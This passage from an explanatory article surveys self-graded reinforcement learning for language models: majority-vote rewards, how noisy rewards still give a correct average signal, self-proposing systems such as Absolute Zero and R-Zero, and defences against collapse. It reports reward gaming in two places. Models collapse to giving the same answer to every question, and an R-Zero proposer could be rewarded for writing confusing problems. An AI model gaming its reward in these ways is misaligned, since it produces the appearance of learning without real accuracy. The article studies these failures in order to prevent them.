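Training subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the added ε and leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the signal is only 0.4 times as strong, but its average direction is still correct.

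Wilson and colleagues checked this by comparing training updates, using a measure that is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Updates based on randomly flipped rewards scored about 1. When the researchers instead flipped rewards by a rule based on answer length, the score fell to 0.29 with 20% flipped and −0.13 with 31% flipped. Updates based on majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested, so the errors in the votes behaved like random ones. Two rewards based on confidence scored slightly lower, at about 0.97, apparently because they favour confident answers to every question.

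In one training step, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the overall update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Of 66 difficult new problems on which the majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

This fits with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Giving the same answer to every question is an error that all the questions share, so it adds up across a batch instead of cancelling out. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps and did not study the later period in which a model might learn to repeat one answer. During those steps, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than independent errors would. They also trained only one model, from the Qwen family, whose members can improve even with rewards unrelated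 to correctness.

### Bringing out what a model already knows

Supporters of self-graded training can reply that a model is often more capable than its first answer shows. If it gets a problem right in six attempts out of ten, training it on its majority answer can make it right nearly every time. This requires no new information, because the model could already find the answer.

Wilson and colleagues' results largely support this description. On the 500 standard problems, training on votes raised single-answer accuracy by about 24 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by less than 3. The model mostly learned to give the answer that would have won the vote on its first try. Training on true answers raised single-answer accuracy by about 26 points and vote accuracy by about 10, so this outside information improved the model in a way that votes did not.

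The reply doesn't fully explain the 13 repaired problems. Their majority answers were wrong at first, so sharpening each answer separately would have reinforced the errors. Practice on some problems seems to have improved skills that the model needed for others. *TTRL* also reports that models can end up more accurate than the votes that trained them. Self-grading can therefore improve accuracy as well as consistency, but this still depends on the model starting out mostly right or making errors that cancel out.

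### Models that set their own problems

In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, a language model writes coding problems of suitable difficulty and then learns to solve them. According to Shafayat and colleagues, a program that runs code checks the solutions. The model controls which problems it practises, but it can't make a wrong solution pass by agreeing with itself.

R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues (2025), uses a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver trains on majority votes, as He and colleagues explain. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is around 50%, and a penalty for repetitive problems.

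The proposer's reward in R-Zero resembles learnability and can fail in a similar way. The solver's answers may split evenly because it has half learned a difficult problem, or because the problem is badly worded and has two reasonable readings. Unlike learnability, which depends on whether the student truly succeeds, R-Zero's reward measures only how consistent the solver's answers are. A proposer could therefore be rewarded for confusing problems, and the solver would then train on whichever reading produced the most common answer. CPMobius, a 2026 system, instead rewards the proposer for changes in the solver's performance, which is a form of learning progress.

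Running the code gives Absolute Zero a stronger check on correctness, but it doesn't show whether the problems are worth solving. A model could endlessly write valid coding exercises that nobody needs, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent did on a small scale with its calculators and leap-year checkers.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that *early stopping* worked well. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their true answers to see when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time, so a few known answers were enough to decide when to stop. Early stopping keeps the gains made before the collapse but can't extend them.

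They also tried *fixed labels*. The original model votes once on every question, and training uses the results as labels throughout. Giving the same answer to everything no longer earns a high reward, because the labels don't change to match it. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and accuracy was comparable. But in the 60/40 example, the label would still be wrong. Wilson and colleagues also found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but produced far less of the update that true answers would have given.

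Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of the problems. They could select these without knowing any answers, by choosing the problems on which the model's answers were most consistent. The model trained on them three times without collapsing, and its accuracy was comparable to that from training on true answers to the whole set. However, this selection keeps any problem on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

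Other methods make a wrong answer less likely to win the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also asks each question in different words and compares the votes. Its voting accuracy stayed stable in experiments where ordinary majority voting declined sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winning answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and labels some answers as wrong. Neither method can detect a mistake the model makes consistently across different wordings of a question.

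*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check answers, which can overturn a wrong answer that the model gives often. He et al. tested rewards that exploit problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. They saw continued improvement without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. Such checks work best in mathematics and programming. A program often can't check an essay or a research plan, so a person or another language model may have to do it.
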